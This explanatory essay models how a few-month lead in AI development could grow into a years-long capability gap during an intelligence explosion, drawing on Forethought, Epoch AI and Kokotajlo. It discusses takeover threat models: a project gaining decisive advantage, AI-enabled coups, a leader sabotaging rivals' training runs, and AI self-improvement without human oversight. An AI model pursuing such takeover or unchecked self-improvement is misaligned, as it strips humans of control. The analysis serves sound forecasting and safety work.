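# How a lead of months becomes a capability gap during an intelligence explosion

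## Why is a lead of a few months worth more when progress speeds up?

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over so much of the work of improving AI that advances that would otherwise take years happen within months or less. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore build a better successor, which could build a better one still.

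This was a thought experiment for decades, but it is now closer to practice. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems carried out 1% of Anthropic's research and development work on their own, with only broad human supervision, in March 2026 and 26% by August. Chan, Winter and colleagues also judge that such gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion.

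So far, trailing the leading AI developer or state by a few months has meant having a somewhat weaker product. If an intelligence explosion sped up progress, the same few months could leave a rival behind by as much progress as used to take several years.

### Lead and capability gap

A lead is the calendar time between one party reaching a given level of AI capability and another reaching it. A capability gap is the difference between what the two parties' systems can do at the same moment. The same lead produces a larger gap when progress is faster, just as two cars travelling ten seconds apart are twice as far from each other at 100 kilometres an hour as at 50.

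The research group Epoch AI measures both the lead in time and the gap in capability with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download), which scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that score five months earlier. Three days after Kimi's release, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The lead was therefore about five months and the gap almost 8 points. Epoch found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to May 2026, with an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by skill, and in cyber capabilities it was six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (October 2026).

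The index also gives a mild real example of a lead gaining value. Since September 2024, when the first models trained to reason at length before answering appeared, the top score has risen by 14 points a year, Epoch AI found, against 6 points a year for models without that training. Four months is worth 2 points at the slower rate and nearly 5 at the faster one. (The measured gap of 8 is larger still. The top score moves in jumps, so a smooth trend is only a rough guide to the gap on a given day.)

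Forecasts of an intelligence explosion mostly measure progress in effective compute or in "years of progress". Effective compute is the computing power used to develop an AI system, multiplied by the efficiency gains from better software. "Software" here covers algorithms, data, fine-tuning and every other source of progress apart from more computing power. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use a growth rate of about 10X a year, a round number based on 4.2X more computing power and 3X better algorithms, whose product is nearer 13. A year of progress is the improvement that one year brought at the pace of about 2020 to 2024, so three years of progress is roughly a 1,000-fold rise in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden (2025) point out in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion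 be?* that three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

The 10X figure may be too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates higher software gains than earlier work did, though the estimates are broadly consistent. Based on that paper, Chan and colleagues say training efficiency doubles every four and a half months, or grows more than 6X a year from software alone.

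### The feedback loop

Suppose a company has AI that can replace its human researchers. It runs many copies to look for better algorithms, better training data and cheaper ways to run experiments. The company uses their findings to build the next AI system, which is more capable, cheaper to run, or both. This gives the company a stronger research workforce on the same chips. That workforce finds more improvements, and the loop repeats. Davidson and Houlden simulate this loop with a fixed number of chips, which makes it a *software* intelligence explosion.

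Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of research. That would be enough for about 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level AI needs no more computing power to run than today's systems. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways that AI progress feeds back into research. Greater capability lets AI do more kinds of research task, and greater efficiency gets more research out of each chip.

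Software improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a feedback loop accelerates progress only if the returns to software research are high enough. These returns, called r, measure how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling comes faster than the last. At exactly 1 the pace stays constant, and below 1 it slows. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) illustrates the first case with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people also meant more people inventing better ways to farm. Nobody knows whether r is above 1 for AI software. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, but for two of the three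 the range of uncertainty extends below 1.

Chips also have feedback loops, but they are slower than those in software. Training a leading AI model takes about three months, and fine-tuning takes much less. A factory can start on a new chip design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate it would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist, and a new factory takes years to build. The software feedback loop also comes first because the work is entirely digital and AI companies already have the data on how to do it.

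Software progress still depends on hardware, though, because researchers test ideas by running experiments, and experiments need chips. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data available suggest that software alone cannot drive an explosion if those experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. Whether they do have to is an open question.

### The arithmetic for two parties

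Take two parties on the same path of progress, one of which starts L months after the other. Whatever the leader can do today, the follower will be able to do L months from now. The gap between them is therefore the progress that the leader made in the last L months:

gap = average pace over the last L months × L

At the old pace, a four-month lead is a gap of four months of progress. If the leader moved ten times as fast during those four months, the gap is forty months of progress at the old pace. By the same reasoning, Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a four-month lead could amount to three years of progress, and gives this a 40% chance.

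The formula assumes that neither party copies or hinders the other. Real rivals copy, and a leader could buy up chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage their training runs. Forethought considers all of these, but the worked numbers below leave them out. These numbers illustrate how the formula behaves on three different paths and are not forecasts.

### Steady exponential growth

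If effective compute grows 10X every year, the leader's advantage as a ratio is 10 to the power of the lead in years. A four-month lead is then worth about 2.2X in any year, and a six-month lead about 3.2X. With the newer, faster estimate for software, the yearly growth rate becomes about 27X, and a four-month lead is worth 3X.

A lead of a few months can become worth much more even if progress does not keep accelerating. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) considers AI research that runs ten times as fast, with no change in the shape of the curve, so that a decade of progress fits into each year. Once both parties are moving at that speed, a four-month lead is worth about 2,000X in effective compute, and this ratio stays constant at a far higher level than before the speedup.

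Whether a gap is "constant" depends on the scale. If the leader's effective compute stays a fixed multiple of the follower's, the difference between them still grows every year. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks linear in Elo ratings but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Effective compute is also an input, and there is no settled way to work out how much better 2.2X as much of it makes a system at designing drugs or breaking into networks.

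### Hyperbolic growth

On a hyperbolic path the growth rate itself keeps rising, so steeply that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord's simplest version makes the speed of improvement proportional to the square of the current level: a system twice as good improves at twice the percentage rate. The level at any moment is then proportional to 1 divided by the time left before the date. The follower has L months more to go than the leader, so the ratio between them is

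1 + L / (time left)

The last column is where this path parts company with the exponential one. Both rows below are for a lead of six months.

| Time left before the date | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months | 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest hyperbola | 1.5X | 2X | 3X | 7X |
| Same, with the feedback strength in Chan and colleagues | 2.8X | 5.9X | 17X | about 150X |

The second row uses weaker feedback, in which the percentage growth rate rises with the level to the power 0.39. This increases the ratio from 7X to 150X, because a path with weaker feedback must already be growing faster to reach the same date. The ratio is therefore sensitive to even a modest change in the exponent, which researchers can estimate only roughly.

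Chan and colleagues work through their own version of this path. If their central figures held and nothing else got in the way, software progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. By the same arithmetic, the leader's software would then be about 18 times as efficient as that of a rival four months behind, compared with less than twice at the start. That gap equals a little under two years of software progress at today's pace. It is less than forty months, which is ten times the four-month lead, because the leader would reach the tenfold pace only at the end of those four months.

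Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes progress would become infinite, and he gives a reason to expect the curve to bend well before that point. In the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's toy model of 1985, AI researchers double computing speed in two years and then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and after four years the speed is infinite. This requires the time for each trip round the loop to shrink towards zero. Ord thinks it far more likely that the loop reaches some minimum duration, after which growth settles into a very fast exponential and the ratio between the parties stops rising. The table's figures for one month before the date require loops much shorter than a month, but training a leading model currently takes about three months.

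### Growth that meets a ceiling

Davidson and colleagues say that accelerating growth is always one part of an S-curve. The simulation by Davidson and Houlden includes a limit on software progress, with r falling at each doubling of software and reaching zero at the limit. They place that limit 6 to 16 years of progress above the point at which AI can fully automate AI research, and they say the range involves a fair amount of guesswork.

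A crude example shows how a ceiling affects a lead. Two companies, one four months ahead of the other, each progress at the old pace until they automate their research. Each then progresses ten times as fast for one year and stops at the same ceiling, which is ten years of old-pace progress above the level at which they automated.

| Months since the leader automated its research | 0 | 4 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
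|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (years of progress since full automation) | 0 | 3.3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Follower | −0.3 | 0 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 10 |
| Gap | 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0 |

The gap widens tenfold in four months, stays the same size for eight, and is gone four months after the leader stops. On a smoother path, it would widen while the leader was moving faster than the follower, peak when their speeds matched, and then shrink. The advantage is temporary, and the follower can close the gap without doing anything clever.

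A higher top speed makes the gap larger but closes it sooner. At thirty times the old pace, the leader makes all ten years of progress in four months, by the time the follower starts. The gap then peaks at ten years, but the follower still catches up eight months after the leader started. The explosion's length relative to the lead matters as much here as its speed.

All this assumes that both parties face the same ceiling on capability. Ord lists several things that could set that ceiling, including the hardware, the training data and limitations of the AI system that started the explosion. Parties that differ in these could level off at different capabilities, leaving part of the gap in place. There could also be a second period in which a short lead produces a large gap. Davidson and colleagues think it plausible that a software explosion would stall and be followed by slower explosions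 driven by better chip designs and more chip factories.

The value of a lead of a few months depends on what the leader can do before it ends. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough to make complete world domination possible. The advantage needed depends on the circumstances, since a technology that could have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, according to the entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

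## How large a gap could a four-month lead become once AI research is automated?

Forethought gives a 40% chance of a three-year gap, about the distance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, in a footnote on the first four months after AI research is fully automated. The estimate counts only software progress and draws on work that Tom Davidson had not yet published. Davidson and Houlden published the model behind it in an August 2025 paper.

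### How the model works

The simulation starts on the day an AI company deploys AI that can replace all its researchers. Davidson and Houlden stipulate that 30 AI systems replace each human, each as capable as the human but thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour as before, but its stock of chips stays the same throughout. The company doesn't pause the work to check that the new systems are safe.

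Software then improves according to a standard equation from the economics of growth:

growth rate of software = constant × S^(λα − β) × C^(λ(1 − α))

S is the level of software and C is the computing power available for experiments. S appears on the right-hand side because AI now does the research, so better software means more research labour. The exponent α measures how much research depends on labour rather than experiments. λ is below 1 because researchers who work in parallel get in each other's way, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Since C is constant, progress accelerates if the returns to software research, r = λα/β, are greater than 1.

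The equation reduces to a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)), where p = λα

With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the paper's median values, each doubling takes about 3% less time than the one before. With r at 2.5, each takes about 12% less. Because r falls towards zero as software nears its limit, an explosion that accelerates at first will later slow down.

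Davidson and Houlden also assume that software was doubling every three months before full automation. They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubled every eight or nine months. They shorten that to six months to allow for improvements made after training, and then to three because more efficient training also makes a more capable model possible, which helps research more than extra copies of the old one would. If full automation speeds up software progress 8X, the first doubling takes 11 days.

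Finally, they assume that half of recent AI progress has come from software and half from computing power. Getting three years of overall progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress.

### The initial speed-up

Davidson and Houlden collect several estimates of how much faster software progress would become on the first day of automation. Five AI researchers, when asked directly, gave estimates that work out at about 10X. The same five gave 28X when they estimated each source of speed-up separately. In another survey, researchers said they would work 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power, which implies 21X. A simple economic model gives 15X, because making every researcher 30 times as fast speeds up progress by 5.5X, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by only 2.8X.

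Davidson and Houlden use a range of 2X to 32X with a median of 8X, below most of these answers. They chose low figures because weaker AI systems will probably have made some of the easy improvements before full automation arrives. Most of the evidence is still a few people's guesses about a situation none of them has seen.

### The returns to software research

Eth and Davidson argued in an earlier Forethought paper of 2025 that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate. The best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of research effort. Davidson and Houlden make five adjustments to this number:

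| Step | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Add the value of more capable models | 2.8 |
| Add improvements after training, such as fine-tuning | 4 |
| Remove growth in computing power for experiments | 3 |
| Remove growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Allow for easy gains used up by about 2030 | 1.2 |

In the second-last step, Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16 because researchers may have been finding easy improvements each time larger hardware became available, which a company with a fixed stock of chips could not do. The factor comes from comparing two estimates of how long efficiency takes to double. Epoch AI's estimate was nine months, while OpenAI measured efficiency at a fixed level of performance and found 16 months.

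The value of more capable models is much harder to estimate. Davidson and Houlden multiply by 2 to account for it, but small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The paper does not calculate r for these alternatives, but carrying 1.7 through the remaining steps gives an r of about 1.0, at which progress does not accelerate, and using 2.5 gives 1.5. Either choice would be defensible, so the median of 1.2 is weak evidence that r is above 1.

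The range used for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and r starts above 1 in about 60% of the simulations. The more recent estimates that Chan and colleagues cite are in the upper half of that range but are no more decisive.

### The distance to the limits of software

Davidson and Houlden start by comparing AI training with human learning. A lifetime of human learning takes roughly 10^24 arithmetic operations, and they suppose that training the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28. People would then learn with 10,000 times less computation than that AI, though Davidson and Houlden give a range of 100 to a million times less.

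They next estimate how much better than a brain a learning system could be. The brain has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about a billion data points in 30 years, if it processes one a second. By the rules of thumb for training language models, that is far too little data for so many connections, and correcting the imbalance might make learning 10 to 100,000 times more efficient. People also spend most of their lives learning things that have nothing to do with AI research. They add up gains of this kind to get another 4 to 10 factors of ten, for a total of 6 to 16, and count each factor of ten as a year of progress.

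Some of these gains have no real evidence behind them, and the paper calls this input "a massive remaining uncertainty". An upper end of 16 for the limit could easily be too low. Raising it by six years barely changes the odds of three years of progress, but adds about ten percentage points to the odds of ten years.

### What the simulations show

Davidson and Houlden draw thousands of combinations of inputs and count how often progress exceeds a given amount. They round the main results to 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. The other two rows show results from variants of the model.

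| | 3 years or more, within a year | 3 years or more, within four months | 10 years or more, within a year | 10 years or more, within four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 56% | 41% | 17% | 12% |
| With time to retrain models | 57% | 41% | 19% | 14% |
| With gradual automation | 59% | 48% | 32% | 24% |

The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that six years of progress might take a company from 30,000 AIs doing research at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, to 30 million superintelligent ones thinking 120 times as fast. A rival six years of progress behind would still have the first workforce when the leader had the second.

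To produce three years of progress in four months at a steady pace, software would have to improve 18 times as fast as before. Software is half of progress and computing power is frozen, so an 8X speed-up in software is a 4X speed-up overall, which brings 16 months of progress in four months. A 32X speed-up brings more than five years, and a 2X speed-up brings only four months, the same as before. These calculations are not in the paper. Only about a fifth of the paper's range for the initial speed-up lies above 18X, so the rest of the 40% must come from cases in which progress accelerates after the start.

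It is unclear which four months the estimate covers. The coup report refers to the first four months after full automation. The August paper says only that progress is "compressed into" four months, but its appendix describes looking in each simulation for "a 1 year period" that contains enough progress, which suggests that the estimate covers the fastest period, whenever it occurs.

The difference can be large. The next table applies the paper's doubling rule, assuming an initial speed-up of 8X and a limit 11 years of progress away. It counts eight doublings of software as a year of progress. These figures are also not from the paper.

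| r at full automation | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the first four months | 13 months | 19 months | 31 months |
| Progress in the fastest four months | 13 months | 21 months | 69 months |

At the median r of 1.2, the first four months after full automation and the fastest four months bring similar amounts of progress, and neither is close to three years' worth. At an r of 1.7, the fastest four months begin nearly three months after full automation and bring more than twice as much progress as the first four. The gap from a four-month lead is widest when the lead spans the fastest four months. The 40% is therefore probably the chance that the gap reaches three years at some point. The chance that it does so within four months of full automation would be lower.

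### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

The most serious objection is that AI researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. With 900 times the labour and the same chips, each unit of labour would have 1/900 of the computing power it had before. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to the idea of a software intelligence explosion.

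The growth equation largely settles the matter by assumption. It sets the "elasticity of substitution" between labour and computing power at 1, which means that enough extra labour can always make up for a shortage of experiments. With an elasticity below 1, research has a maximum speed however many AI researchers the company runs. Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally at the start, and ignore the penalty for working in parallel. At an elasticity of 1, 900 times the labour is worth 30 times the research input. At 0.83 it is worth about 10 times, and no amount of labour could ever be worth more than 32 times. At 0.5, the maximum is only twice the original input. (These are illustrative sums and not estimates of the real elasticity.)

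Davidson and Houlden reply that the most important experiments use about as much computing power as training a leading model. Companies have not been able to run more of these over time, because training runs have grown along with the supply of chips, yet software has still improved. They therefore cut r only from 4 to 3 to account for computing power no longer growing. But their reply implies that research needs experiments at the largest scale, and that is the condition under which Chan and colleagues doubt that software alone could drive an explosion.

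According to Davidson and Houlden, the economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubted in 2025 that a software explosion would continue past a tenfold improvement in algorithms. The paper equates a tenfold improvement with about one year of progress. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a four-month lead could not grow into a three-year gap through software alone, however fast the leader moved at first.

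### Training time, data and a gradual start

A three-month training run would take up most of a four-month lead. In the retraining variant, the company avoids this by using some of its software gains to shorten runs, halving training time each time the pace of progress doubles. This requires about one extra doubling of software for every five. The results hardly change, partly because the same adjustment reduces the slowdown near the limit. However, the variant assumes that training can keep getting shorter, and a minimum length for a useful run would limit the pace of progress.

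Another objection is that AI progress has relied on ever more training data, and the internet has already supplied most of what it can. Forethought answers that software progress consists of getting the same capabilities from less computing power and less data, so the feedback loop does not need a growing supply of data. This answers part of the objection, but past software gains came while data was also growing, and extrapolating them to a period without that growth requires a further assumption.

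Full automation will not arrive in a day either. In the gradual variant, AI starts by adding 10% to the speed of software progress, and its contribution grows over five years. Here the chance of ten years of progress within four months doubles. This is probably because Davidson and Houlden also raise the median r to 1.7 and move the limits three years further away, rather than because automation is gradual. They change these values because the simulation starts earlier, before the easy gains are gone.

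None of the simulation's variants includes a deliberate pause. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common capability limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and wrote that companies must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. A leader that kept to such limits would not follow the simulated path.

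### A faster forecast

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, forecasts a quicker explosion. Its median forecast is eight months from an AI that surpasses human programmers to one that is superintelligent at AI research. Davidson and Houlden convert this, very roughly, to six years of progress. The scenario then has another five months of rapid progress, worth perhaps four more years.

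Six years of progress in eight months averages three years every four months, so the outcome that Davidson and Houlden give a 40% chance is close to the central case in *AI 2027*. They put only about 20% on an explosion faster than the whole scenario, because the leader would have to keep up that pace for more than a year. For the *AI 2027* forecast, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland relied less on r than Davidson and Houlden did, and more on estimates of how long human researchers would need to build superhuman AI without help.

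### New evidence on AI doing AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI can choose experiments, as opposed to writing the code for them. Nobody had a good measure of this when the paper came out. On eight research tasks, the AI system under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, ran the experiments. The paper compared 20 AI models with the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts, who had the same coding agent and the same budget of 40 hours on one advanced chip.

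The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached scores comparable to the experts' with 2.3 times less computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this efficiency doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

Halving the hours of experiments an AI needs to learn something helps as much as doubling the speed of its chips. If the trend carried over to research at the leading companies, better judgement could provide some of the progress that Davidson and Houlden's critics expect only from more chips. Jaffe and Sherburn put their new growth rate into another forecasting model, the AI Futures Model. The probability that improving research judgement would be enough to sustain an explosion rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive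 extrapolations.

The trend may not carry over to an intelligence explosion. The tasks had quick, clear scores and needed only one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The quality of the final results, regardless of computing power, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 solutions and found no component that was new to the research literature. Most of the better solutions combined known methods, as did most of the human experts' solutions. An explosion that produced several years' worth of progress might need more invention than that.

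Evidence from inside the companies is harder to interpret. The news agency AP (2026) reported in November that, according to an assessment by the evaluation organisation METR, Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is far below the ninefold overall pace that would turn a four-month lead into three years of progress, but Anthropic had not fully automated its research. Outsiders can check little of METR's reasoning because, according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

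Recent data also cast doubt on two of the model's fixed assumptions. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, whereas Davidson and Houlden attribute half of that growth to software. If the true share were two thirds, four months at their median 8X speed-up would bring 21 months of progress instead of 16.

The other assumption is the old pace of progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the top score on its index has grown 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. Three years of progress at the old pace would take only about 19 months at the newer one. The difference in what the two developers' systems can do would be the same, but a rival that kept up the newer pace would need about half as long to make that much progress.

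## Would rivals catch up or fall further behind?

The claim that a four-month lead could become a three-year gap assumes that the follower repeats the leader's progress without help or hindrance. In 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, looked at what happens to a lead when rivals share ideas. He argued that one project could stay ahead through years of fast progress, but later found a mistake in his reasoning.

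### Kokotajlo's argument

Many AI safety researchers at the time expected a gradual "takeoff", in which AI transforms the world over years. Paul Christiano compared it to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. People who took this view often concluded that no single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture but still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world, whether or not it chose to.

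Kokotajlo based this on the history of warfare. In chess, a player rated 400 Elo points above another wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910, and that several times in the past 300 years the strongest state could have conquered the world of thirty years before. Iron-hulled steamships, for instance, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No state ever got thirty years ahead of all the others. But if progress ran 10 times faster, thirty years' worth would take three years, and at 100 times faster it would take a little under four months. Kokotajlo thought a lead of that length would be enough.

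In Kokotajlo's toy model, the leader can stay ahead without out-innovating everyone else. Each project can use all published ideas as well as its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most ideas. He expected secrets to last, because spying and leaks would not become 10 to 100 times faster along with research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But Christiano replied that a project needs chips, energy and other companies' technology, so one that traded its inventions would advance much faster than one that kept them to itself.

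### The flaw

Kokotajlo mistakenly treated a stock of secret ideas as a fixed length of time. Suppose the leader's secrets are worth three years of progress at the old pace. If everyone speeds up tenfold, a rival can make that much progress in under four months. To remain three years ahead, the leader would need secrets worth thirty years at the old pace.

How large a lead the leader could build up depends on where its progress comes from. Kokotajlo compared two projects that each keep all their ideas secret to identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart and stay three seconds apart as they accelerate. If the leader instead gets 90% of its new ideas from published work, it is as though a strong wind blew equally on both cars and provided 90% of their acceleration. The distance between the cars then grows slightly, while the time between them shrinks dramatically.

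Kokotajlo withdrew the argument but still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He wrote that it would probably be enough for one company to be doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years.

Full automation could push the share well above 30%. A leader whose AI systems do most of the world's AI research, and who publishes none of it, gets little help from other groups' research and gives its rivals little. The forecast of a three-year gap is for a case like this. That gap would be only a tenth of the thirty years in Kokotajlo's analogy, although a year of AI progress and a year of industrial progress are hard to compare.

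### A simple model of copying

Most real cases lie between complete secrecy and complete sharing. The following model is an illustration and does not come from the literature. The leader makes four years of progress per calendar year, and the follower's own research produces one. Copying closes the gap at a rate of c per year:

change in the gap per year = 4 − 1 − c × gap

The gap stops growing at 3/c, when copying brings the follower three years of progress a year. Because c is a rate, it can be greater than 1. The table starts from a gap of four months.

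| c | Time for copying alone to halve a gap | Gap after one year | Long-run gap | Long-run lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 40 months | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 8 months | 24 months | 3 years | 9 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 12 months | 1 year | 3 months |
| 6 | 6 weeks | 6 months | 6 months | 6 weeks |

When c is 6, the gap grows from four months to six months while the lead shrinks from four months to six weeks, much as in Kokotajlo's example of the wind. When c is 1, both the gap and the lead grow. The lead shrinks in the long run only if c is above 2.25.

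The gap also widens if research speeds up and copying doesn't. If the leader made ten years of progress a year instead of four, the long-run gap would be 9/c years, or 18 months if c is 6. Kokotajlo's point about spies is relevant because c would not rise if theft and leaks still happened at human speed when AI did the research.

In the model, the follower's own research stays at the old pace indefinitely. But a follower that automated its research and had as many chips as the leader would soon progress just as fast, and copying would then close the gap completely. The model therefore suits a follower that has not yet automated its research or is short of chips.

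### Ways to catch up

Published results are the easiest thing to copy, but a leader can stop publishing. It is harder to sell an AI system without helping rivals, who can put questions to it and train their own systems on the answers, a technique called distillation. Chinese organisations are finding increasingly sophisticated ways to do this with American models, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents. But rivals can only distil systems that the leader lets outsiders use.

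Rivals can steal systems that the leader has not released. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, gets the whole system. Forethought expects more attempts as the systems become more valuable, and AI could help the thieves. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with attacks that could read files on a visitor's computer. Better AI could also help the leader defend itself. If the leader is moving at nine times the old pace, a stolen copy will be out of date after two months by what would have been 18 months of progress at the old pace.

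Followers can also wait for costs to fall. Forethought notes that the cost of developing a leading model rises by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3. A training run that needs $1 billion worth of computing power today would need about $110 million worth two years later, even if chips got no cheaper. Smaller groups can therefore often match a leading model one or two years after its release. But this fall comes from better algorithms, so followers would benefit much less if the leading company's AI systems discovered those algorithms and the company kept them secret.

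The leader, meanwhile, gets its own savings immediately. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol performs about as well as its earlier GPT-6 Astra but costs roughly 15% as much per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

### Ways to pull away

Automating research would make secrets easier to keep. If AI systems do a company's research, fewer people need to understand its newest methods, so fewer could leak them or take them to another employer.

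The leader could also release its systems later. Anthropic developed Claude Sonnet 3.5 between January and March 2024 and released it in June. Forethought expects such delays to grow as AI becomes more dangerous, and thinks companies may never release the most powerful military and hacking capabilities. If the leader were moving at nine times the old pace, even a three-month delay would keep 27 months' worth of progress from rivals. Those that relied on distillation would be at least that far behind.

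With a big enough lead, a company could also act against its rivals directly. It could buy up chips, including new ones designed by its own AI, lobby for restrictions on competitors in the name of national security, or hack into rivals' training runs and sabotage them. Forethought considers sabotage risky, and more likely if the government supports it or nobody can trace it. All three would take time. A cyberattack might take days, but a new law or a large delivery of chips could easily take longer than a four-month lead.

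A government could speed this up by merging its country's AI projects into one and pooling their chips. A US congressional commission has called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. Forethought thinks centralisation could produce a lead of many years, but does not model it. A follower's government could also merge its country's projects and pool their chips.

### How many developers would there be?

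Forethought expects fewer projects at the frontier in future. By one estimate it cites, the largest training run will cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027, and AI has the high fixed costs and low running costs of a natural monopoly. But the coup report also lists four reasons why the number might rise, which it considers weaker overall:

- The number of groups training near-frontier models has grown. In Epoch AI's data on the most expensive models, four groups appear between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after that.
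- Catching up with little computing power may be getting easier, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model.
- Thieves may put more effort into stealing model weights.
- Higher profits may attract more companies.

The growing number of groups is good evidence that there are more followers, but weak evidence of how many companies can lead. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American "frontier champions" and dozens of strong Chinese developers. The number of followers still matters because the leader's advantage over the rest of the world depends on whichever follower copies best.

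### How long leads last now

Leads among the top American companies are currently very short. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous best was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the recent trend of 14 points a year, the difference equals about four months of progress. But about a week later, Epoch AI found OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly level with Fable 5.2, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places both models at the top of the index. Going by release dates, Anthropic's lead was therefore about a week, despite a gap of about four months of progress.

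Google was close too. In October its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, three points below the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

Differences this small are near the limit of what the index can measure. Lee gave GPT-6 Astra 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and by late October its score was 169, a change equal to two and a half months of progress. The order also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis ranks Fable 5.2 above GPT-6.2 Astra, while *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but describes it as bad at software engineering.

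All these tests cover released models, but companies have stronger ones in-house. Two companies' work on one famous problem gives some evidence about those. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem, 3-SAT, takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model had found the core of a separate refutation on 16 October, before there was a published OpenAI proof to copy. It is unclear who was first, because OpenAI's release date does not show when its own model found the answer. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's release, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

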